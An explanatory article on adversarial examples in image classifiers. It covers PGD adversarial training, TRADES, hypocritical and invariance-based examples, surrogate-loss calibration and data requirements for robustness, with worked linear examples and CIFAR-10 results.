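# Adversarial examples that survive standard adversarial training, and defences that target them

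## Adversarial examples, PGD adversarial training and TRADES

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer on it. In a familiar case, a change to a photograph that no person would notice can make a model label a pig as an airliner. Adversarial training defends against this by repeatedly attacking the model with altered inputs during training and teaching it to answer correctly on those as well. This stops many adversarial examples from working, but not all of them.

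The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's group and Biggio's group independently found a general method for producing adversarial examples against neural networks, and Szegedy's group coined the name. NIST lists three classes of defence that have remained effective against later attacks: adversarial training; randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over random noise; and formal verification, which means trying to prove that no small change to an input alters the output. Adversarial training takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

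### Classifiers and losses

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters and written as θ in the formulas below.

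Developers train a model by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. They don't minimise the number of mistakes itself because it stays constant under most tiny changes to the parameters and jumps at others, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss shows which small changes to the parameters would lower it.

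An attacker can use the same methods, but holds the parameters fixed and searches for a change to the input that makes the loss as large as possible (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Lecture 11*, MIT course notes).

### Norms, budgets and threat models

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace the image of the pig with one of an airliner. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which caps the size of the change as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Some work also uses ℓ0, the number of values changed. The common CIFAR-10 setting is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. The inputs within an ℓ∞ budget form a box around the original.

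The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any mistake or a particular one, such as getting malware classified as harmless. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, just as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything except the key. They also insist that researchers state a threat model for any defence they propose, because without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works or any experiment could.

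Researchers generally accept that a norm does not capture what people see. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

### A linear example

A classifier with two inputs and weights 2 and −1 is enough to show the mechanism. Its score is twice the first input minus the second, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.3) scores 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the classifier predicts positive, which we assume is correct.

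An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the first number by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε, and raise the second by ε, which reduces it by another ε. This is the most damaging change allowed, so the score falls by at most 3ε, and the prediction can flip once ε exceeds 0.7/3, or about 0.233. At ε = 0.25, the attacked input is (0.25, 0.55) and the score is −0.05.

The ε needed to flip the prediction depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the same score falls by at most √5 times ε, so the prediction flips at an ε of about 0.313. Under ℓ1, the attacker does best to change only the first number, and needs an ε of 0.35.

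The 3 in this example is the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of inputs in a linear model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) centred their explanation on this growth. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 8/255, this is about 96 times the average weight, even though the change to each colour value is too small to see.

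Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too linearly. From this they derived a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every input number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear model, this gives the exact worst case.

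This explanation is less certain for deep networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, with a different linear function in each region of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient version lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. So the two-weight example shows how small changes add up, but it doesn't settle why deep networks have adversarial examples.

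### The PGD attack

If the slope changes along the way, one large step based on the slope at the start can miss the worst point in the box. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the slope at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for both training and testing. In symbols:

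$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the input after t steps, y its correct label, L the loss, α the step size, and Π the projection back into the allowed set. The procedure for an ℓ∞ budget is as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the box around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
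3. Move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the box, and keep pixel values in their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In the linear example, with ε = 0.25, α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, the original input as the starting point, the first step reaches (0.4, 0.4), where the score is 0.4. The second reaches (0.3, 0.5), where the score is 0.1. A full third step would reach (0.2, 0.6), which is outside the box, so the projection moves it back to (0.25, 0.55). The score there is −0.05, so the attack succeeds. The fast gradient sign method would have reached the same corner in one step. The extra steps help only when the gradient varies from place to place, as it does in a deep network.

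PGD can also fail to find an adversarial example that exists. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with higher loss that PGD cannot find.

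### PGD adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on a half-and-half mixture of the loss on clean inputs and the loss on fast-gradient ones. Mądry and colleagues put PGD in place of the one-step attack and wrote the whole aim down as a single optimisation problem, of a kind that goes back to Abraham Wald's statistics of the 1930s and 1940s:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

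The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ to each input that causes the highest loss. The developer then solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data as small as possible. The formula is attractive because a small enough worst-case loss on an input guarantees that no allowed change to that input can fool the model.

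In practice, training only approximates this. The developer draws a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current model, and trains the model on the attacked images with their original labels. The developer then repeats the process with a new batch and the updated model. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale.

It isn't obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem says that the gradient at the worst-case input is the right one to follow, but it assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, so Mądry and colleagues relied on seeing the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

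PGD adversarial training trains the model to give the labelled class everywhere in the box around each training image. In the linear example with ε = 0.1, the ordinary loss on the input with score 0.7 is about 0.40. The lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51, and training tries to reduce this larger loss.

Training copies the original image's label to every point in the box, assuming that it still applies, without anyone checking the altered images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption explicit with a labelling oracle, an idealised judge who gives the true class of any input or declares that it has none. For digits, the oracle stands for human readers. The training objective is sound only where the oracle would give the same answer throughout the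 box.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the error under attack, or robust error, as the sum of the ordinary error and what they call the boundary error. The ordinary error counts inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error counts inputs the model gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it. In the linear example, the input with score 0.7 adds to the boundary error once ε exceeds 0.233.

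The two parts can pull against each other. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which the inputs lie on a line and the true class alternates from one stretch of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary mistakes, yet an attacker can push every input across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs and no attack can make it worse. Which is better depends on how much one cares about each kind of error, and TRADES puts that choice into the loss as a weight. The name stands for "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization". In the form given by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, the loss is

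$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}\left(p_\theta(x), y\right) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

where p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered input. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another: for each class, multiply the first probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the second, and add up the results. It is zero when the two sets agree.

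In the linear example at ε = 0.1, the score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.668 for the positive class. The allowed change that produces the largest divergence from this output lowers the score to 0.4 and the probability to 0.599. The divergence is about 0.010, so with λ = 6 the penalty adds about 0.06 to the clean loss of 0.40.

Differences in TRADES notation can confuse readers. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ, set it to 1 or 6 in their main experiments, and left the second term as a general loss. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the weight β and put the two arguments of the KL term in the opposite order. In both notations, a larger weight puts more emphasis on robustness.

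TRADES also uses PGD to find the inner maximum, but it searches for the point where the output differs most from the output on the original image. At the original image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero too and PGD would not move if it started there. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image first.

TRADES therefore requires the model to classify the training image correctly and to keep its probabilities nearly unchanged everywhere in the box around that image. Only the first term uses the label. The second term applies in the same way to images the model gets wrong and to images with no label, and Zhang and colleagues pointed out that developers could use it to train on unlabelled data.

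### Four kinds of surviving example

A surviving adversarial example is one that still causes errors in a model trained with PGD adversarial training or TRADES. The term covers four different kinds of failure.

The simplest kind of surviving example is the within-budget example. The model classifies the original input correctly but misclassifies the changed one, even though the change stays within the training budget and leaves the true class the same. Adversarial training is meant to remove these cases, but some remain, partly because it minimises a surrogate loss on a limited set of images, against an attack that only approximates the worst case. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Among the CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026), it ranges from 27% to 64% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

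In an invariance-based example, by contrast, the true class changes but the prediction doesn't. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gave an early formal definition, and Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such examples inside the norm budget. Tramèr and colleagues add the condition that the oracle must assign the altered input some class, which rules out smudges. They show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to 20 pixels, while an overly invariant model still predicts 3. The linear classifier can also fail this way. Suppose the true class is positive exactly when the first number is larger than the second. Moving (0.5, 0.3) to (0.38, 0.42) makes the true class negative, but the score is still 0.34. No change within that budget of 0.12 alters the classifier's prediction, so it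 wrongly labels the new point positive.

Tao and colleagues define a hypocritical example as an input that the model misclassifies, altered within the budget so that the model classifies it correctly. For example, the linear classifier gives the input (0.2, 0.6) a score of −0.2, which is wrong because the true class is positive. A change of size ε can raise the score by at most 3ε. With ε = 0.1, the input can become (0.3, 0.5), which scores 0.1 and is classified correctly. The attack is PGD with the sign reversed, so it steps towards lower loss. Such changes might help when the model is in use, but they are harmful when someone slips the altered inputs into the data on which a buyer or regulator tests the model, because the test results then miss errors that will return on ordinary inputs.

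The last kind lies outside the trained threat model. The attacker uses a larger budget, a different norm, or a change that no norm describes well, such as rotating or deforming the image. The linear classifier withstands every ℓ∞ change of size 0.2 to the input (0.5, 0.3), but lowering only the first number by 0.36 brings the score to −0.02. According to Zhao and colleagues, conventional adversarial training generally concentrates on a single type of perturbation, so such gaps are expected. Carlini and colleagues would not count these examples as breaking the defence, because it was not claimed to stop them, but they consider them worth knowing about because they may show that the defence has limited practical use.

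## Proofs about what the two training objectives leave out

PGD adversarial training and TRADES each minimise an objective, and some adversarial examples survive because of how that objective is defined, however well the training goes. Hypocritical examples are the clearest case, because the proof is short and applies to every classifier.

### Splitting the risks

Tao and colleagues work with four error rates, which they call risks. Each is the share of inputs for which a certain thing is true:

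- natural risk, R_nat: the model gets the unaltered input wrong;
- adversarial risk, R_adv: some change within the budget leads to a wrong answer (another name for robust error);
- hypocritical risk, R_hyp: some change within the budget leads to the right answer;
- stability risk, R_sta: some change within the budget leads to a different answer from the one on the unaltered input.

Leaving the input alone counts as a change of size zero. Write D for all inputs, D⁺ for those the model classifies correctly and D⁻ for those it gets wrong. Tao and colleagues prove three equations:

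$$R_{adv}(D) = R_{nat} + (1 - R_{nat})\, R_{adv}(D^{+})$$

$$R_{hyp}(D) = 1 - \left(1 - R_{hyp}(D^{-})\right) R_{nat}$$

$$R_{sta}(D) = (1 - R_{nat})\, R_{adv}(D^{+}) + R_{nat}\, R_{sta}(D^{-}), \qquad R_{sta}(D^{-}) \ge R_{hyp}(D^{-})$$

Each proof splits the inputs into those the model classifies correctly (D⁺) and those it misclassifies (D⁻), then adds up the results. The first equation restates the split into ordinary and boundary error behind TRADES, with the boundary error written as a product. For hypocritical risk, every input in D⁺ counts automatically, so the informative term is R_hyp(D⁻), the share of misclassified inputs that an attacker can get the model to classify correctly. For stability risk, a changed prediction on an input in D⁺ is always wrong, but one on an input in D⁻ may be either right or wrong, which gives the inequality.

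The equation for adversarial risk doesn't include R_hyp(D⁻). Suppose two classifiers make the same mistakes and behave identically around every image they get right. Around each mistake, the first gives the same wrong class throughout the box, while the second gives the correct class somewhere in it. An attacker can hide all of the second classifier's mistakes but none of the first's. Their adversarial risks are equal, so a developer who minimises adversarial risk has no reason to prefer either. During PGD adversarial training, cross-entropy does push the classifier somewhat on misclassified images, but towards the correct label, never towards the same wrong answer throughout the box.

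The TRADES penalty doesn't use the labels, so it is a smooth stand-in for stability risk. By the third equation, stability risk is at least as large as the share of all inputs that are hideable mistakes, so a low stability risk keeps that share low. This protection is only partial, because the developer can also lower stability risk by making correct answers more stable and leaving the mistakes as they were.

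Tao and colleagues measured these quantities on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model from PGD adversarial training classified 84.08% of clean test images correctly, 51.98% of adversarially perturbed ones and 96.92% of hypocritically perturbed ones. It misclassified 1,592 of the 10,000 clean images, and hypocritical perturbations hid 1,284 of those mistakes, or 81%. Testing it only on hypocritically perturbed images would give an error rate of 3% instead of 16%. The TRADES model scored 81.05% on clean images and 95.17% on hypocritically perturbed ones, so the perturbations hid 1,412 of its 1,895 mistakes, or 75%.

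The table gives their accuracies in per cent for several training methods. The last two columns follow from the equations.

| Training | Clean | Adversarial | Hypocritical | Correct answers an attacker can overturn | Mistakes an attacker can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD | 84.08 | 51.98 | 96.92 | 38 | 81 |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 88.13 | 48.26 | 98.88 | 45 | 91 |
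| TRADES, λ = 6 | 81.05 | 53.32 | 95.17 | 34 | 75 |
| TRADES, λ = 20 | 75.74 | 52.84 | 90.23 | 30 | 60 |
| TRADES, λ = 100 | 65.82 | 47.78 | 79.30 | 27 | 39 |

A heavier TRADES penalty lowers the share of mistakes that the attack can hide, mainly because the model makes many more mistakes that the attack cannot hide. These rise from 1.1% of all test images at λ = 1 to 20.7% at λ = 100. Hideable mistakes do not become rarer over the same range. They make up 10.8% of test images at λ = 1, 14.5% at λ = 20 and 13.5% at λ = 100.

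These shares are also lower bounds, since PGD can miss hypocritical examples. When Tao and colleagues used the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the hideable share rose to 83% for PGD adversarial training and 79% for TRADES at λ = 6, which narrows the gap between the two methods. Computing the exact share is intractable for ordinary networks, but Tao and colleagues prove an upper bound for a special architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to the input. Each score can therefore move by at most ε, so a mistake cannot be hidden if the top score exceeds the correct class's score by at least 2ε. PGD hid 47% of that model's mistakes, and the upper bound for any attack within the budget was 63%.

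Some of the drop in accuracy may be unavoidable. Tao and colleagues adapt the striped line from the TRADES paper so that inputs in every other stretch of length ε are always positive, and inputs in the stretches between are positive a quarter of the time. The most accurate classifier alternates its answers with the stripes and gets one input in eight wrong, but a small shift into the next stretch makes it classify any of those inputs correctly. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets three in eight wrong, and shifting the inputs never changes its answer. In a second example, where a straight line has to separate the inside of a circle from the outside, almost any move of the line that lowers adversarial risk on correct answers also raises hypocritical risk on mistakes.

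### Why maximising cross-entropy can miss a mistake

The equations assume an attacker who finds a change to the input that causes a misclassification whenever one exists. In PGD adversarial training, the attacker instead looks for the change that gives the highest cross-entropy. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this attacker can miss a misclassification even when it finds the highest cross-entropy.

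Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error count. The developer can therefore keep errors low by minimising cross-entropy, but an attacker who maximises it only raises the upper bound, which need not increase the number of errors.

Suppose there are three classes, the true class is the first, and the attacker can reach two points. At the first point, the model's probabilities are (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), so the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy loss is about 1.05 (−ln 0.35). At the second, the probabilities are (0.48, 0.52, 0), so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.73 (−ln 0.48). An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first point and reports that the attack failed.

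More generally, a loss below ln 2 guarantees a correct answer, because the true class then has more than half the probability. With K classes, a loss above ln K guarantees a wrong answer, because some other class must then have more probability than the true one. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. This range runs from about 0.69 to 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and up to 6.91 for a thousand classes. With two classes the range disappears, so maximising cross-entropy finds a mistake whenever there is one.

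Robey and colleagues also work through an example with a linear classifier that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and gets the scores (1, 0, 0). Within an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0), the loss is 0.97 and the prediction is still correct. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) instead gives the scores (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the model wrongly picks the third class, even though the loss is lower, at 0.92. Maximizing cross-entropy raises both wrong scores a little relative to the correct one, but raising one of them a lot would have caused an error.

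They propose that the attacker instead maximise a margin, which is the score of one chosen wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The attacker runs this search once for each wrong class and keeps the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example. If it is negative, none exists within the budget, since a model errs only when some wrong class outscores the correct one. This holds for any network if the attacker finds the true maximum, but gradient steps on a deep network don't guarantee finding it, whether the objective is a margin or cross-entropy.

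In practice the difference is modest. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 46.74% of test images under ten steps of PGD and 43.64% under ten steps of the margin attack. The margin attack also required more computation because it ran a separate search for every class. Robey and colleagues have identified a real source of missed adversarial examples, but PGD finds most of the examples their attack finds.

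A worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 guarantees that every prediction in the box is correct, so their broader claim that using a surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness is too strong. The guarantee doesn't cover images whose worst-case loss stays above 0.69, which include every image that an attacker can still make the model misclassify. Zhang and colleagues made the more careful criticism that the PGD training objective, though an upper bound on robust error, may be a loose one.

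### Calibrated and consistent losses

With two classes the attacker's problem goes away, but the developer can still go wrong by minimising a surrogate loss. A surrogate loss is calibrated if, at any single input, minimising the expected loss also minimises the expected error. It is consistent if the same holds for averages over a whole data distribution. In ordinary classification the two properties coincide for the usual losses, and two-class cross-entropy, also called the logistic loss, has both.

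When an attacker can move the input, a nearly minimal logistic loss no longer guarantees a nearly minimal error. Take an input that is equally likely to be positive or negative, such as a scrawl that half of all readers would call a 1 and half a 7. A classifier that gives one answer throughout the box of points the attacker can reach is wrong half the time, and no classifier can do better. Suppose the classifier instead scores +0.01 at some points in the box and −0.01 at others. The attacker can always move to a point whose score has the opposite sign to the label, so the classifier is wrong every time. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is about 0.698, against a minimum of 0.693. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the error stays at 100%.

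Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, turn this into a general condition. Write φ(α) for the loss when the true class has score α. For φ to be calibrated against an attacker, it must be calibrated in the ordinary sense, and a score of zero must not minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-\alpha)$$

These two requirements are also sufficient for losses that never rise as the score rises and that fall strictly around zero.

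No convex loss can pass the test, because zero always minimises the expression. Zero is the midpoint of α and −α, and a convex function's value at a midpoint is never above the average of its values at the two endpoints. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, had already proved that convex losses fail for linear models.

Some non-convex losses do pass. The ordinary sigmoid loss fails because the losses at any score and at its negative add up to the same total, so a score of zero ties for the minimum. Shifting the sigmoid so that it drops most steeply at a score of 1 breaks the tie. The average loss is then 0.73 at a score of zero and 0.51 at a score of 5 or −5, so the classifier gets a lower loss by committing to either answer.

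Even a calibrated loss may fail on a whole distribution, because the boxes around different inputs overlap and the best answer for one input depends on its neighbours. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues prove in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) that no continuous surrogate is consistent against an attacker without assumptions about the data. This result contradicts a claim by Bao and colleagues. They also prove that the worst case of a convex loss over the box, which PGD adversarial training uses, isn't calibrated for several simple model families, including networks with one hidden layer.

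Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from how a score of exactly zero is treated. Meunier and colleagues point out that the two earlier papers count it as an error whichever label is true, while the classical theory assigns it to one of the classes. The difference matters because the problem arises at scores near zero.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes a more exact condition for losses, such as the logistic, that are minimised by a score of zero when both labels are equally likely. These losses are consistent on a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique "up to degeneracy", meaning that any two best classifiers disagree only on inputs where either answer, or any mixture of the two, would be equally good. The ambiguous scrawl fails this condition because "always positive" and "always negative"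 are both best there, but a mixture of them is wrong every time.

If the classes lie more than twice the budget apart, some classifier can bring the worst-case logistic loss close to zero, and a loss that low forces the robust error close to zero too. The failures need inputs whose class is uncertain at the scale of the budget, so they better explain the adversarial examples that survive on ambiguous photographs than those that survive on a clear picture of a ship.

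TRADES needs separate treatment because its loss has two terms. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible ordinary error. They use ordinary calibration theory to bound the part that comes from mistakes on clean inputs. The rest is boundary error, which comes from correct answers that an attacker can flip. To flip one, the attacker must find a nearby point whose score is zero or has the opposite sign, and the penalty term is at least 1 at any such point. The researchers show that the bound is tight for some distributions and classifiers, and they describe the multi-class version as a heuristic.

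Robey and colleagues remark, without a proof, that the divergence term makes TRADES uncalibrated. The ambiguous scrawl supports this claim for the common version with the KL penalty. With scores of +0.01 and −0.01 in the box and λ = 6, the TRADES loss is only about 0.0003 above its minimum, yet the attacker still succeeds every time. The KL penalty is tiny when two sets of probabilities are almost identical, even if they fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

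### How much data robust learning needs

Even with a perfect loss and a perfect optimiser, too little training data could leave a model with adversarial examples on new inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple kind of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus noise, where θ is an unknown vector with d entries of typical size 1. The noise is Gaussian and independent in each entry, with a standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, each entry carries little information about the label, but all the entries together carry a lot.

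One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy on this data. For accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, they prove that any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\epsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples. With fewer, its expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is almost as bad as guessing. This lower bound assumes that nature draws θ at random from a standard Gaussian. In the other direction, averaging on the order of ε²√d examples is enough, for budgets up to a quarter, so the requirement is exact apart from the logarithm.

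The one-example classifier uses the example itself, multiplied by its label, as its list of weights, so each weight is mostly noise. When the classifier scores a new input, the noise largely cancels and the small true signals add up. But an attacker gains ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear example, and the noise doesn't cancel in that sum. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the attack stops working once n is around ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d.

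The lower bound depends on how well θ can be estimated from n examples. The best estimate has entries of typical size √n/σ, and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times bigger. If even that entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from each positive input and add it to each negative one. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those n examples, so no classifier trained on them can do better than chance. The attack works while n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d), which gives the formula.

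The result limits every algorithm, whatever its loss and computing power. A good robust classifier does exist for this data when the budget is small enough (the one whose weights are θ), but the learner lacks the information to find it. This explanation is compatible with that of Robey and colleagues, who blame the surrogate loss for much of the slow progress in robustness. A better loss can help up to the limit imposed by the data.

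But the gap depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, each only slightly more likely than not to agree with the label's pattern. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. The square-root law therefore applies to the Gaussian data, and a developer can't use it to work out how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

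### Sensitivity against invariance

More data would not help if the training objective rewards the wrong answer, and Tramèr and colleagues show when it does. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every input is closer to all other inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and other norms fail this test for photographs. In their example, pasting a pineapple over the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture replaces the subject, while adding random noise of equal ℓ2 size makes no perceptible difference.

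Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a certain input a different true class. Because the distance is misaligned, another input can be further away than ε* and still belong to the original class. If the developer trains with a budget of at most ε*, the objective doesn't cover that distant input, and the model may get it wrong. If the developer successfully trains with a larger budget, the model keeps its original answer at the point where the true class has changed, which makes that point an invariance-based example.

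The linear example shows both cases. The true class is positive when the first number is larger than the second, so the smallest ℓ∞ move that changes the class of the input (0.5, 0.3) is about 0.1. The point (0.8, 0.6) is 0.3 away and still positive, but training on the original input with a budget of 0.1 doesn't prevent the classifier from labelling it negative. With a budget of 0.15, training pushes the classifier to label (0.38, 0.42) positive, although its true class is negative.

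The argument is stronger for large budgets, where successful training forces an error, than for small ones, where it only permits one. A classifier that agreed with the oracle everywhere would make neither kind of error, so the argument shows only that no budget in a misaligned norm prevents both.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification problem perfectly. Given such a distance and one labelled example per class, a developer could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example. Conversely, a developer with a perfect classifier could construct an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise.

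The trade-off also applies to TRADES. The penalty that makes mistakes harder to hide also pushes the model to keep its outputs steady throughout the box, including any part where the true class is different.

Tramèr and colleagues construct a dataset where a model can ignore real changes of class and still do well on ordinary test data. The first feature is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. The second feature is +1 or −1, and in naturally occurring data it is almost unrelated to the class. But people remove unusual inputs when they collect and clean a dataset, and in the cleaned data its sign matches the class about 95% of the time when the parameter α is 0.1. Another d features are each weakly correlated with the class, and a small share δ of the labels are wrong.

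A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of about 95% on the cleaned data, leaving the wrong labels aside, even at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. No change smaller than 1 can flip that feature's sign. But changing the first feature by slightly more than ½ flips the true class, so an attacker can always produce an input on which this classifier disagrees with the oracle.

Tramèr and colleagues prove a companion result about excessive sensitivity. They argue that the most accurate ordinary classifier on the cleaned data puts small weights on the d faint features, so an attacker can change its answer by shifting each of them by an amount on the order of 1/√d. This proof needs an extra assumption, because the wrong labels occur independently of the features. A classifier that reads only the first feature is therefore already as accurate as possible, and it withstands such changes.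 Tramèr and colleagues mention an alternative in which the first feature is hard to learn, which makes the faint features useful.

The construction also suggests a remedy. A developer who knows that the second feature should be irrelevant can randomise it in the training data, which removes the shortcut and leaves the first feature as the only reliable guide.

### From the proofs to trained networks

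The equations for the risks hold for every classifier, so they can't be used to predict how a particular network will behave. PGD adversarial training cut the share of mistakes that perturbations could hide on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 81%, although nothing in the equations implied that it would protect against hypocritical examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, perturbations hid 52% of the TRADES model's mistakes and 47% of the PGD-trained model's, although the equations implied that TRADES would do better. Tao and colleagues attribute this to a penalty weight of 6, which they consider too small for that dataset. When they trained a network against hypocritical examples alone, it also became harder to fool with ordinary adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues suggest that the training made the network's output change more slowly overall, which none of the equations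 covers.

The calibration theorems apply as the loss approaches its minimum over all possible functions, or over a simple family, on the full data distribution. Training a deep network minimises the average loss over a fixed set of images, using gradient steps that may stop far from the minimum. The network's performance under attack can also keep improving on those images while getting worse on new ones, which researchers call robust overfitting. A particular adversarial example may therefore survive for reasons other than an uncalibrated loss, and switching to a calibrated loss might not remove it.

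The classifier that uses only the second feature proves that an overly invariant solution can exist and score well. Whether PGD adversarial training finds such a solution on real images depends on the network and the data. For a real photograph, even ε* is unknown until people have labelled altered versions of the photograph.

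## Attack benchmarks that count the surviving examples

Researchers count the adversarial examples that survive in a trained network by attacking it on every test image and recording how many correct answers they can overturn. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the altered image through the model. If an attack fails, however, the benchmark doesn't show whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value.

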